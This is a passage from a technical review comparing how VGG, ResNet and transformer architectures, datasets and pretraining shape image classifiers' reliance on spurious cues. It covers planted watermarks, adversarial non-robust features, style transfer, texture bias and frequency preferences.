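The results do not consistently support the idea across datasets. The first row seems to support it: in the fine-tuned networks, segments 0 to 2 account for 39% of the watermark's encoding in ResNet-18 and 19% in VGG-11. On Waterbirds the difference is only four points, and the standard error for one of VGG-11's segments alone is 2.8 points. On CelebA the difference is reversed.

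The comparison also depends on the last segment counted. When segment 3 is included, VGG-11 has the higher total on all three datasets after fine-tuning. It encodes 72% of the watermark in segment 3, while ResNet-18 encodes it across more of the network. After training from scratch, the two networks have nearly equal totals for the watermark through segment 2, and ResNet-18 has the higher total through segment 3. Segments with the same number can also contain different numbers of layers, so a difference of one segment is weak evidence of a difference in depth.

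Early encoding also does not go with greater reliance. The fine-tuned ResNet-18 encoded more of the strong watermark in its first three segments than VGG-11 did, but had less than half of VGG-11's excess error.

The kind of cue seems to matter more than the presence of skip connections. Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, found that a spurious feature's visual complexity is correlated with the depth at which it appears in a network and with how much the network relies on it. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), researchers trained ResNet-18 on medical images with a planted cue that always matched the disease, then measured how confident its predictions were at intermediate layers. The network became unusually confident in its earliest layers when the cue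 was noise spread over the image, and mainly in later layers when the cue was confined to a small area. The researchers suggest that diffuse noise consists of low-level features, which need little processing, whereas a localised cue needs more.

A network without skip connections can also reach its answer in early layers when a cue is present. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a VGG16 trained on handwritten Japanese characters with a spurious patch added. The researchers measured prediction depth, the layer by which a simple classifier applied to the network's features gives the network's final answer. Most predictions settled in the initial layers with the patch, while the network used more layers without it. Prediction depth measures where the answer becomes readable, whereas encoding measures which layers have to learn something for the damage to occur. A patch could therefore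 be readable early in VGG and still have most of its encoding in a late segment.

### The core features are mostly still there

Forgetting is concentrated at the end of the network. In the fine-tuned networks with the common skew, the last layer accounts for 76% of forgetting on the strong watermark in both VGG-11 and ResNet-18. It accounts for 67% in both on Waterbirds, and for 67% in VGG-11 and 80% in ResNet-18 on CelebA.

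Keeping the rest of the skewed network and training only the last layer on clean data removes about three quarters of the excess error on the strong watermark. VGG-11's error falls from 52% to about 18%, and ResNet-18's from 25% to about 9%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects is therefore still in the final features, but a classifier trained on skewed data gives it too little weight.

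Retraining the last layer tests the argument that an easy cue leaves little error to drive learning of the core feature. If skip connections made this problem worse, more of ResNet-18's loss should come from its features, and retraining the last layer should recover less of it. The share recovered was the same in both networks on the watermark and the background, and larger in ResNet-18 on CelebA. However, these networks started from ImageNet weights, so they already had features for recognising objects. The result also held in a stricter test with networks trained from scratch, where retraining the last layer recovered 75% of the loss for VGG-11 and 74% for ResNet-18 on the strong watermark.

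Segments 0 to 3 contribute little to forgetting in either fine-tuned network. On the strong watermark, they account for most of the encoding but only about 3% of the forgetting in VGG-11 and 5% in ResNet-18. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that in shortcut learning, earlier layers encode the spurious feature, and later layers then gradually forget the core features because the spurious one already predicts the label.

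In an earlier workshop paper, *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, the same researchers, Tsoy and Konstantinov, planted a patch in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pictures and also identified forgetting as a key reason for the loss of accuracy. A patch on every picture of a class affected the deeper layers more than a patch on only some of the pictures. The later results are similar. In ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the strong watermark, the last layer's share of forgetting was 67% with the rare skew and 74% with the common one.

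### Dataset matters more than architecture

Tsoy and Konstantinov also calculated what percentage of the variation in their localisation results each part of the set-up explains. Those results show where in a network encoding and forgetting occur, not how much accuracy the network loses.

| Process and training | Dataset | Architecture | Skew frequency | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, fine-tuned | 45.7% | 26.3% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
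| Forgetting, fine-tuned | 14.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% | 33.5% |
| Encoding, from scratch | 40.7% | 23.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Forgetting, from scratch | 18.8% | 13.7% | 4.6% | 2.1% |

For encoding in fine-tuned networks, the dataset explains 45.7% of the variation and the architecture 26.3%, a total of 72.0%. The paper reports that the two together explain 83.8%. The larger figure probably includes variation from particular combinations of dataset and architecture. That would fit the encoding results above, where the order of VGG-11 and ResNet-18 changes from one dataset to another. In networks trained from scratch, dataset and architecture together explain 79.4%.

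In fine-tuned networks, the optimiser and the skew frequency together explain 57.0% of the variation in forgetting. In networks trained from scratch, they explain little, while dataset and architecture together account for 51.8%. Tsoy and Konstantinov take this as a sign that forgetting works differently in the two cases.

The architecture figures reflect all the differences among VGG-11, ResNet-18, DeiT-Ti and ConvNeXt-T, including the difference between convolutional networks and transformers, so they do not isolate the effect of skip connections. The experiments that trained models from scratch left out ConvNeXt-T because of the compute it required, and DeiT-Ti failed to train on Waterbirds.

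The localisation scores have some practical value. The researchers retrained VGG-11, ResNet-18 and DeiT-Ti on skewed data while raising or lowering the learning rate of one segment, or two neighbouring ones, by a factor of three. A regression that included the encoding and forgetting scores explained 54% of the variation in how much a lower learning rate helped, and 36% for a higher one. Slower learning tended to help most in segments with high encoding and low forgetting scores. The scores also helped predict the effect of freezing parts of the network, but not of changing weight decay. This suggests that they carry some information about where the harm arises, though no single segment was responsible for all of it.

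### Other differences between VGG-11 and ResNet-18

VGG-11's larger losses do not show that skip connections protect a network, because the two architectures differ in several other ways.

ResNet-18 relied less on the watermark than VGG-11 did, even though it has 18 layers and VGG-11 has 11. Hermann and colleagues found a larger bias in deeper plain networks, which might suggest the opposite result. But those networks were fully connected, and depth may have a different effect in a residual network, where many paths are short.

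ResNet-18 also has batch normalisation after each convolution, which the standard VGG-11 lacks. Normalisation affects how quickly the layers learn, so it could affect which features they learn first. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* also lists a VGG-11 with batch normalisation, whose ImageNet accuracy is 70.4%, compared with 69.0% for the standard version. Training both versions on the same skews would measure the effect of normalisation alone.

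The networks' final layers also differ, which could greatly affect how each network uses the watermark. ResNet-18 averages each feature map over its 49 positions before classifying the picture. VGG-11 instead feeds all 49 positions of its 512 maps into a fully connected layer with 4,096 units. That layer has 49 × 512 × 4,096, or about 103 million, weights, out of the 132.9 million parameters PyTorch lists for the whole network. The layer can learn separate weights for the corner where the watermark appears. In ResNet-18, averaging shrinks a response at a single position to 1/49 of its size. The actual dilution is smaller because a watermark affects several neighbouring positions in the late layers.

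A background that fills the picture is diluted much less by averaging. The difference in final layers could therefore explain why VGG-11 did so much worse on the watermark and only slightly worse, or no worse, on the other cues, and why the locality prediction seems to fail. Replacing VGG-11's fully connected layers with an average and a single linear layer would test this explanation, which the hybrids do not.

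ImageNet pretraining is hard to rule out as an explanation, even though PyTorch's pretrained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar ImageNet accuracy (69.0% and 69.8%). After fine-tuning on clean data, ResNet-18 had a clearly lower error on CIFAR-10 than VGG-11, and pretraining reduced its excess error far more, so its ImageNet features evidently transferred better. ConvNeXt-T, which had the highest ImageNet accuracy of the three convolutional networks (82.5%), also had the smallest excess error on the watermark and on Waterbirds, but not on CelebA.

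Pretraining can also introduce spurious features. *Do ImageNet-Trained Models Learn Shortcuts?* reports that both convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet learn to depend on particular frequency patterns, meaning certain scales of coarse or fine detail in an image. If VGG-11 and ResNet-18 learned different patterns during pretraining, they would have started fine-tuning with different biases.

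General accuracy could also affect reliance, even after the clean error is subtracted, because a watermark helps a network more if the network is worse at recognising the objects. This may have contributed to the fine-tuned results on CIFAR-10, where VGG-11's clean error was about 7% and ResNet-18's about 4%. It is a weaker explanation for the results from scratch, where the clean errors were equal. But those errors were measured after training on 50,000 clean pictures. VGG-11 might still have had more difficulty learning the objects when only about 390 pictures were clean and all the others had a watermark.

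Comparing ResNet-18 with He and colleagues' plain 18-layer network would avoid most of these problems, because the two differ only in their skip connections and were about equally accurate on ImageNet. Repeating Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments on this pair would show how much of the difference between VGG-11 and ResNet-18 comes from the skip connections.

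## Texture, style and imperceptible cues in VGG and ResNet

Tsoy and Konstantinov planted cues that people can see. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups compared how VGG and ResNet handle other low-level cues, including patterns too faint to notice, surface texture and waves of a single frequency. Some results suggested that ResNet uses patterns that mean nothing to people more than VGG does, and one paper traced a difference between the two networks to skip connections. Neither finding is direct evidence about spurious features.

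### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but a classifier gives a different answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such pictures exploit real regularities in the data. In their terms, with labels y of −1 and +1, a feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

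average of y × f(x) > 0

It is non-robust if small changes δ to the picture can reverse that agreement:

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) < 0

To test whether a network could learn anything from non-robust features alone, the researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training picture until a trained ResNet-50 assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat" and faint patterns that the ResNet-50 associated with cats. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 colour values, the changes would be about 0.009 each on a scale from 0 to 1.

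They made one version with random new labels and another in which every class took the next class's label. They then trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary pictures with correct labels. They also used a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
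| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising, because everything a person could see in those training pictures was paired with the wrong label. The explanation is supported by a control experiment that used a network trained to resist adversarial examples to make the alterations. A new network trained on these pictures scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. It had learned to give the visible objects the wrong labels, because the alterations left it little else to learn.

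Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the pictures with shifted labels. Architectures that learned more from the ResNet-50's patterns were also more easily fooled by adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50. *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer* (Nakano, 2019) points out that VGG learned much less from these patterns than the other architectures did.

The patterns came from a ResNet-50, so the experiment measures how well each architecture learns the patterns that a ResNet-50 uses, a limitation that Nakano also noted. It does not establish that VGG is less sensitive to imperceptible cues in general, because VGG may have imperceptible patterns of its own that a ResNet would learn poorly. Repeating the experiment with alterations made by a VGG would test this. If VGG still learned least, the case that it is less sensitive would be much stronger.

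Non-robust features also differ from the spurious features in Waterbirds. They predict the correct label on new photographs, including those in CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set on which the networks trained on random and shifted labels scored 55% and 44%. They count as spurious only if the network must also handle deliberately altered images. The distinction between robust and non-robust features is disputed. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes the two kinds as entangled in trained networks, and the title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) contradicts the original claim.

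### VGG's advantage in style transfer

Nakano connected VGG's low score to the puzzle of why neural style transfer works well with VGG but poorly with most other networks, including ResNet. Neural style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of another picture. A program adjusts the photograph's pixels, without changing the trained classifier, until the classifier's features match the original photograph in content and the other picture in style.

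Nakano proposed that a ResNet responds to patterns that people can't see. The program can then match the style by the network's measure while producing a picture that looks wrong to a person. If VGG responds to fewer of these patterns, matching its features requires changes that people can see. To test this, he replaced an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist adversarial examples. The pictures were much better, though they had more artefacts than VGG's. He judged them by eye, after choosing the best of several settings for each network.

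Nakano acknowledged a weakness in this explanation. Earlier studies had found VGG only slightly more resistant to adversarial examples than ResNet, and had found AlexNet, a plain network from 2012, more resistant than either. But AlexNet was not known to work for style transfer.

In a reply published with the article, Ilyas and colleagues reported that AlexNet does work if the program uses its early layers. They suggested that the robustness of those layers matters more than the robustness of the network's final answers, and measured it as:

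R = largest change in a layer's output from a tiny change to a picture / typical difference in output between two pictures

R is the average amount a tiny change to a picture can move a layer's output, divided by the average difference between the outputs for two ordinary pictures. If these averages are 2 and 10, R is 0.2. A lower R means a more robust layer. The first few layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the specially trained ResNet-50. VGG's early layers could individually represent style, but its late layers could not.

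VGG and AlexNet both lack skip connections, so the comparison is consistent with skip connections making early features less robust. However, the specially trained ResNet-50 was robust in every layer with all its skip connections in place, so they do not prevent a network from learning robust features.

### Skip connections and peaked feature maps

*Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (Wang, Li and Vasconcelos, 2021) identified skip connections as the main reason for ResNet's poor results in style transfer. Style transfer works even with a VGG whose weights are random, which learned features cannot explain. A ResNet-50 with random weights failed almost completely.

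The researchers varied the filter size, depth, batch normalisation, number of maps and method of shrinking the maps, as well as the skip connections. They illustrate the result with a series of random networks:

- Removing the skip connections from ResNet-50 greatly improved the pictures.
- Three further changes made the network more like VGG and improved the pictures a little more. They replaced the opening 7×7 filters with 3×3 ones, used simpler blocks, and added max pooling between stages.
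- Restoring the skip connections to this VGG-like network ruined the pictures again.

The last two networks differ only in their skip connections, so the experiment is better evidence of what skip connections cause than any comparison between standard VGG and ResNet. However, the reader has to judge the pictures by eye.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the mechanism in the way style transfer represents style. If Fᵢₖ is the response of feature map i at position k, the program computes for each pair of maps:

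Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

This number is large when maps i and j respond strongly in the same places. The program minimises the sum of the squared differences between the new picture's numbers and the style picture's, so the largest numbers dominate. A 10% mismatch adds 100 to the total for a number of 100, but only 0.01 for a number of 1.

In the deep layers of networks with skip connections, a few responses were much larger than the rest. The researchers measured this with normalised entropy. They first converted the N responses in a layer into shares pᵢ that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

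pᵢ = exp(Fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ)

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln N

Equal responses give an entropy of 1, and a single dominant response gives an entropy near 0. On ten style pictures, entropy fell with depth in the random networks with skip connections, in some cases almost to zero. It stayed high and fairly constant in the random networks without skip connections.

The likely cause is the ReLU that follows each addition. A block's input is never negative, so any positive output makes a large response larger, and only a strongly negative output can reduce it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a block may be unable to produce a large negative output in one map without producing large positive ones in others. They followed responses at randomly chosen positions through the layers and found that when peaks shrank in one map, larger peaks appeared elsewhere. Moving the addition ahead of the previous ReLU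 should reduce the growth of large responses, but one such design lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 62%.

Their remedy leaves the network unchanged. Before comparing two pictures, the program passes their features through the softmax function, which shrinks the peaks. The researchers asked online workers which of two results looked more like the style picture, and 30 people judged each pair.

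| Comparison | Preferred first | Preferred second |
|---|---|---|
| Trained ResNet-50, without and with softmax | 17.0% | 83.0% |
| Random ResNet-50, without and with softmax | 15.7% | 84.3% |
| Trained VGG-19, without and with softmax | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| Trained VGG-19 without softmax, trained ResNet-50 with it | 33.3% | 66.7% |

With this change, ResNet-50 overtook the standard VGG method, while VGG itself gained almost nothing.

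The remedy also explains why style-transfer quality does not measure reliance on spurious features. The softmax is used only to compare pictures and does not alter the classifier. Adding it reversed people's preference, but a trained ResNet-50 would still give the same answer to every photograph and rely on the same cues. The random networks are an even clearer case, because without training labels they could not have learned that any cue predicts a label.

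Low entropy doesn't mean a network has lost features, either, because the measure depends on the size of the responses as well as their pattern. Four responses of 1, 0, 0 and 0 have an entropy of 0.91, but multiplying them all by ten lowers it to 0.001. A linear classifier could undo that difference with weights a tenth as large. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying the responses by a small constant also worked as a remedy, which suggests that size was a large part of the problem. This may also be why their result seems to conflict with Yao's finding that ResNet-18's final features had full rank, since a few large responses within each picture do not necessarily reduce the rank.

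The peaks could still affect shortcut learning. If a few maps dominate the late layers at the start of training, the features in those maps may have an advantage. No experiment here tests whether they have this advantage, or whether they would more often be spurious than core.

### Texture against shape

The cue-conflict test measures more directly what a classifier uses. Geirhos and Michaelis gave 1,280 cue-conflict pictures to human volunteers and to four networks trained on ImageNet. The table includes only answers that matched the shape or the texture.

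| Viewer | Skip connections | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | No | 17.2% | 82.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| GoogLeNet | No | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| AlexNet | No | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| People | – | 95.9% | 4.1% |

VGG-16 has a lower shape score than ResNet-50, which is evidence against skip connections being the main cause of texture bias. VGG-16 and AlexNet, which both lack skip connections, are 26 points apart, with ResNet-50 between them, so other differences in design or training can matter more than skip connections. The five-point gap between VGG-16 and ResNet-50 is hard to interpret because the test used only one trained copy of each network.

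The same paper includes evidence that texture bias does not require early features to reach the classifier unprocessed. It tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can combine information only within small patches. The figures below are top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among the network's five best guesses. For the last column, the researchers trained and tested the networks on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, which removes most of the useful texture.

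| Network | Widest patch | Ordinary pictures | Repainted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Not restricted | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Patches of 9 × 9 pixels, slightly smaller than those on ResNet-18's most direct path, contain enough information to reach 70% accuracy on ordinary photographs. But a BagNet processes each patch through many layers, and Alain and Bengio's probes showed that a ResNet-50's early features are poor predictors on their own. Recognising fine texture well can therefore take a deep network, even though the texture is local. VGG-16 can do this without skip connections, which fits its strong texture bias.

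More recent work has mainly questioned the test. The convolutional networks in the 2026 study by Kim and colleagues had a shape bias of 16%, close to VGG-16's score, but only a quarter of their answers matched either cue. A small difference in shape bias could just as easily come from a failure to recognise altered shapes as from a preference for texture. The 2025 objection, that texture covers more of the test pictures than shape, applies equally to VGG and ResNet, so it affects the overall level of texture bias more than which network scores higher.

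*Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) uses dilation, which spreads out the positions that a pooling step compares, to make convolutional networks rely more on shape. Pooling had already emerged as a source of bias in 2020 experiments with much simpler pictures.

### Datasets with a single feature

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, removed the competition between cues and asked which single features each architecture could learn. Their pictures were 32 × 32 grids of grey values, made according to the formula:

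x = εyv + w

The label y is −1 or +1, v is a fixed pattern, ε is its strength, and w is random noise that has no component along v. In the main experiment, v was a wave of light and dark stripes, which are narrower and more numerous at higher frequencies. Frequency here describes detail within a picture, unlike in kernel theory.

A weighted sum of the pixels, with the values of v as weights, solves the task perfectly. It equals exactly εy because the noise cancels out. Finding this solution is harder because, with ε = 1 and a noise level of 3, the noise has about 9,200 times as much energy as the pattern. Logistic regression, which also uses a weighted sum of the pixels, still learned the rule for every wave.

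The convolutional networks VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 (which stacks earlier features alongside later ones instead of adding them) all fitted their 10,000 training pictures almost perfectly, but on new pictures each did well for some waves and poorly for others. When a network failed, it had memorised the noise instead of learning the pattern. Each architecture succeeded on a different set of waves, so the same cue can be highly available to one network and hardly available to another.

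Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then removed all the pooling layers and adjusted the fully connected layers to fit. Accuracy became much more uniform across frequencies, and it also improved even though the networks now had more capacity to memorise.

Pooling can favour some waves over others in two ways, the first of which is by losing information. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between +1 and −1. Averaging neighbouring pairs gives zero everywhere, so the wave disappears. Keeping every second pixel gives +1 everywhere, which looks the same as a uniformly bright row, so any noise in the overall brightness then mixes with the signal.

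The second is slower learning, which can occur even when a perfect solution still exists. In a simplified linear network, the speed depends on how strongly the pooling filter passes the wave that carries the label, m, compared with the wave it passes most strongly, m_max:

ζ = ε²m² / (σ²m_max²)

Here σ is the noise level. If the filter passes the useful wave at a tenth of the strength of the strongest wave, ζ is 100 times smaller than at full strength, and noise in the other waves dominates early training.

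These results make it hard to attribute the different frequency preferences of VGG and ResNet to skip connections. Removing pooling eliminated most of the unevenness, even though the skip connections remained. Skip connections may still matter in combination with pooling, since ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which both carry early features forward, had the strongest preferences of the networks tested. But neither network was trained without those connections, and the paper left the contribution of individual components to future work.

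The waves were only a convenient choice of pattern. To find each architecture's own order of preference, the researchers measured how sensitive its score f is to a pattern v before training, averaged over random weights:

sensitivity = average of (v · ∂f/∂x)²

They ranked a full set of patterns by this measure and called them neural anisotropy directions. They then built datasets that each had one of these patterns as the only feature, and test accuracy fell steadily from the highest-ranked pattern to the lowest. An untrained network's sensitivity to a cue therefore predicts how available that cue will be.

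In a further test, they planted pairs of these patterns in CIFAR-10 pictures and trained a ResNet-18 on them. Each of the two patterns could be positive or negative in each of three colour channels, giving 2⁶ = 64 combinations, enough to encode the ten classes. The planted cue always matched the label. With patterns from the top of the ranking, the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures was very low. With patterns from the bottom, it was almost as high as if the network had been trained without the cue. A cue that perfectly predicts the label can therefore reduce accuracy severely or hardly at all, depending on how well it suits the architecture. Tsoy and Konstantinov compared VGG and ResNet on one watermark, so their result may partly reflect which network that watermark suits.

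### Two features that both work

In a follow-up, *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) gave networks two features that each predicted the label. They divided CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five and added a fourth channel to the three colour channels. The new channel contained noise and one planted pattern that indicated the group. A network could predict the group by recognising the objects or by computing a weighted sum of the new channel. After training, the researchers tested which source it used.

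A small fully connected network always used the planted pattern, which is the simpler solution. ResNet-18 and LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, used the pattern only when it came near the top of their own ranking. When it ranked lower, they used the photographs instead, even though doing so took a far more complicated function and gave lower test accuracy. The change was abrupt, and the convolutional networks seemed to use either the pattern or the photographs, but not both.

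This limits the argument from simplicity bias. In Teney and colleagues' experiments, fully connected networks relied more on digits than on photographs, and the fully connected network here followed the same pattern. For convolutional networks, however, a weighted sum of pixels can be mathematically simple but hard to learn, so a theory that ranks features only by the simplicity of the function would wrongly predict which feature they rely on.

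LeNet shows this behaviour without skip connections, so they are not needed for it. We can't tell from this experiment whether they strengthen it, because the point at which each network switched between the two sources depends on the noise in the planted channel as well as the architecture. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues set that noise three times higher for ResNet-18 than for LeNet, choosing each level to make the switch clear.

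## How much architecture matters beside data and pretraining

Studies that compare VGG and ResNet with fully connected networks and transformers show how much reliance on spurious features can change when the architecture changes more drastically. Several of them also varied the pretraining, the strength of the planted correlation or the final layer, so the effects of these factors can be compared with that of architecture within one experiment.

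These contrasts do not isolate the effect of skip connections, because vision transformers also have them. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and updates each patch with information from all the others in a step called attention. Each attention step has a skip connection around it.

### A white square that gives away the class

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, put a white square of 4 × 4 pixels into every training picture, at a position that depended on the class. They trained a convolutional network, a multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network) and a vision transformer on four datasets: handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10. They then tested each network with and without the square:

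accuracy difference = |accuracy with the square − accuracy without it|

All three networks were nearly perfect with the square and much worse without it. On every dataset, the difference was largest for the transformer and smallest for the convolutional network, with the perceptron in between. The paper gives the sizes only in charts. A higher learning rate and longer training each increased the difference for all three networks. Suhail and Sethi suggest that large steps push a network towards the easiest pattern to learn, while small steps give it time to learn other features.

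General accuracy may explain part of the ranking. Since accuracy with the square is close to 100%, the difference is roughly the error without it. A network that would reach 60% on CIFAR-10 after clean training would have a difference of about 40 points even if training with the square had not lowered its accuracy on images without it. Using excess clean error instead would remove those 40 points. This correction could matter most for the transformer, because transformers tend to need more training data than convolutional networks.

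Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in a student abstract also titled *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, looked for the cause of the transformer's result. Attention alone doesn't use a patch's position in the picture, so transformers normally add positional encodings, which are numbers that mark each position. Without them, the transformer's accuracy difference came close to the convolutional network's. This makes sense because shuffling the patches would then leave the answer unchanged, so the position of a white square would be very hard to detect. Both versions have the same skip connections, so the change must come from how available the cue is.

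The paper's summary contradicts this result, saying that transformers without positional encodings ignored the real content of the pictures most completely. The summary may refer to a second planted cue, the brightness of one region, which a network might detect without knowing each patch's position, but the paper does not say so.

### The same order of preference in three architectures

Suhail and Sethi's networks could either use an easy cue or learn a hard task. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) gave networks several equally predictive cues. In one dataset, the colour, shape, size and orientation of a simple figure always changed together, so any one of them gave the right label for all three classes. The researchers then tested the networks on every combination of the four cues and counted how often the answer matched each cue. A network that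 uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% (chance) for each of the others.

In one study, a feed-forward network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer were each trained ten times. All three relied most on colour, with scores near 100%. The feed-forward network and the transformer were at chance on the other cues, while ResNet-20 also relied somewhat on size, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, all three relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age.

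The feed-forward network behaved like the transformer, and the ResNet was the least extreme of the three. If skip connections were the main cause of such preferences, the feed-forward network should have differed from the other two.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the shared ranking to the cues' Kolmogorov complexity, the length of each cue's shortest possible description. According to earlier theory, far more settings of a network's weights compute functions with short descriptions than with long ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple function. Their estimates of each cue's complexity agreed well with the networks' preferences.

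Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had found the opposite pattern with waves, where each architecture succeeded on a different set. The two results may be compatible, because colour is much simpler to describe than shape, whereas waves of different frequencies are about equally simple, which leaves more room for the architecture to influence what a network learns.

Pretraining can also change which cues a network uses. In *DiagViB-6* (2021), a benchmark that controls six image properties, networks had to predict an object's position while other properties also matched the label. Only a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet used the other properties instead. The paper suggests that pretraining made its features partly insensitive to position because ImageNet labels contain little information about it.

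### A plain and a residual network on mixed sounds

*SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) compared a plain network with a residual one on sound recordings. Each recording mixes a foreground sound, such as a cough, with a quieter background, such as a vacuum cleaner. Each network classifies new recordings after receiving one or five labelled examples of each class. In the familiar test, the new recordings have the same backgrounds as the examples of their class. In the shifted test, the backgrounds no longer match the classes. The gap between the two accuracies measures reliance on the background.

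The plain network, Conv64, has four convolutional layers, and the residual network is a ResNet-12. To find out where background information enters, the researchers attached four different classifiers to the output of each intermediate stage. The table shows the four classifiers' average results with five examples per class.

| Stage | Network | Familiar test | Shifted test | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
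| 1 | Conv64 | 51.2% | 44.9% | 6.3 |
| 1 | ResNet-12 | 51.1% | 44.6% | 6.5 |
| 2 | Conv64 | 57.8% | 50.0% | 7.8 |
| 2 | ResNet-12 | 57.5% | 51.0% | 6.5 |
| 3 | Conv64 | 58.7% | 51.0% | 7.8 |
| 3 | ResNet-12 | 61.7% | 54.8% | 6.9 |

In both networks, the gap is above six points after the first stage and persists through the later ones, so a background cue can survive several layers without skip connections. With one example per class, the plain network's gap was 5 to 8 points, while ResNet-12's was never above 3.2 points. Abu Ayoub and colleagues attribute the small gaps in ResNet-12 to the number of examples, but the plain network's gaps did not shrink in the same way.

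The complete networks, Conv64 and ResNet-12, show no consistent difference either. Across sixteen classification methods with five examples per class, ResNet-12 had the larger gap with eight methods and the smaller gap with the other eight. Its average gap was only half a point larger. The networks also differ in depth, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of skip connections.

The method mattered much more, with the gap on ResNet-12 ranging from about 3 to 13 points. The researchers trace much of this range to the length of the feature vector, the list of numbers that represents a recording. In one version of Conv64, adding a background shortened the average vector by about 30% but barely changed its direction. The shorter length counts as evidence of a different class in a method that measures distances, but has no effect in one that compares only directions.

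Comparing feature directions helped less in the residual network. One method that does this had a gap of 6.0 points on Conv64 and 11.2 on ResNet-12. *SpurAudio* concludes that the background also affects the direction of ResNet-12's features, which makes the background harder to separate from the foreground. This is some evidence that a residual network can mix a spurious cue more thoroughly with the core features. But the paper concludes elsewhere that ResNet-12 separates foreground from background better than Conv64, and the even split across methods supports neither conclusion.

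### Pretraining can reverse the ranking

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, compared transformers with a later version of ResNet on Waterbirds, using networks pretrained on either 1.3 million or 12.8 million ImageNet images. The table gives accuracy on the worst group after fine-tuning.

| Network | Weights | Smaller pretraining set | Larger pretraining set |
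|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 22 million | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 24 million | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| Base transformer | 86 million | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 211 million | 60.3% | 80.5% |

The transformers did better than the ResNets after pretraining on the larger set and worse after pretraining on the smaller one. A study that used only one of these sets would have found one architecture clearly better, but which one would have depended on the set. The transformers pretrained on the smaller set also had different data augmentation (random changes to the training images), so the amount of data may not account for the whole reversal.

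Ghosal and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to their learning more from the few pictures that break the correlation. When they removed 90% of the training pictures of waterbirds on land, a ResNet's accuracy on the worst group fell almost to chance, while a transformer's fell less. The networks may also have learned the core features directly from the larger pretraining set, since its classes include many of the bird species in Waterbirds.

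The researchers also credit attention across the whole picture. Accuracy on the worst group fell steadily as they limited each patch to information from nearer neighbours. This would fit the idea that a preference for local patterns encourages reliance on spurious features. However, they imposed the limit only at test time, on a network trained without it, so accuracy may have fallen simply because the limit damaged the network.

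Later comparisons did not find a general advantage for transformers. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained 78 networks on Waterbirds, including VGGs, ResNets, newer convolutional networks and transformers, and found no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and transformers. One of the newer convolutional networks, a ConvNeXt pretrained on the larger ImageNet set, reached 88.9% accuracy on the worst group, almost the same as Ghosal's best transformer. Some of the transformers might have done better with tuning, because the default settings did not suit them.

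*Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025) repeated the comparison on Waterbirds with a fixed computing budget and found no significant difference on the worst group between the best transformers and the best convolutional networks. *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency* (2022) found that shortcut learning was common in transformers, especially in simpler models and with small datasets. This fits the results after pretraining on the smaller set.

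### Retraining only the last layer

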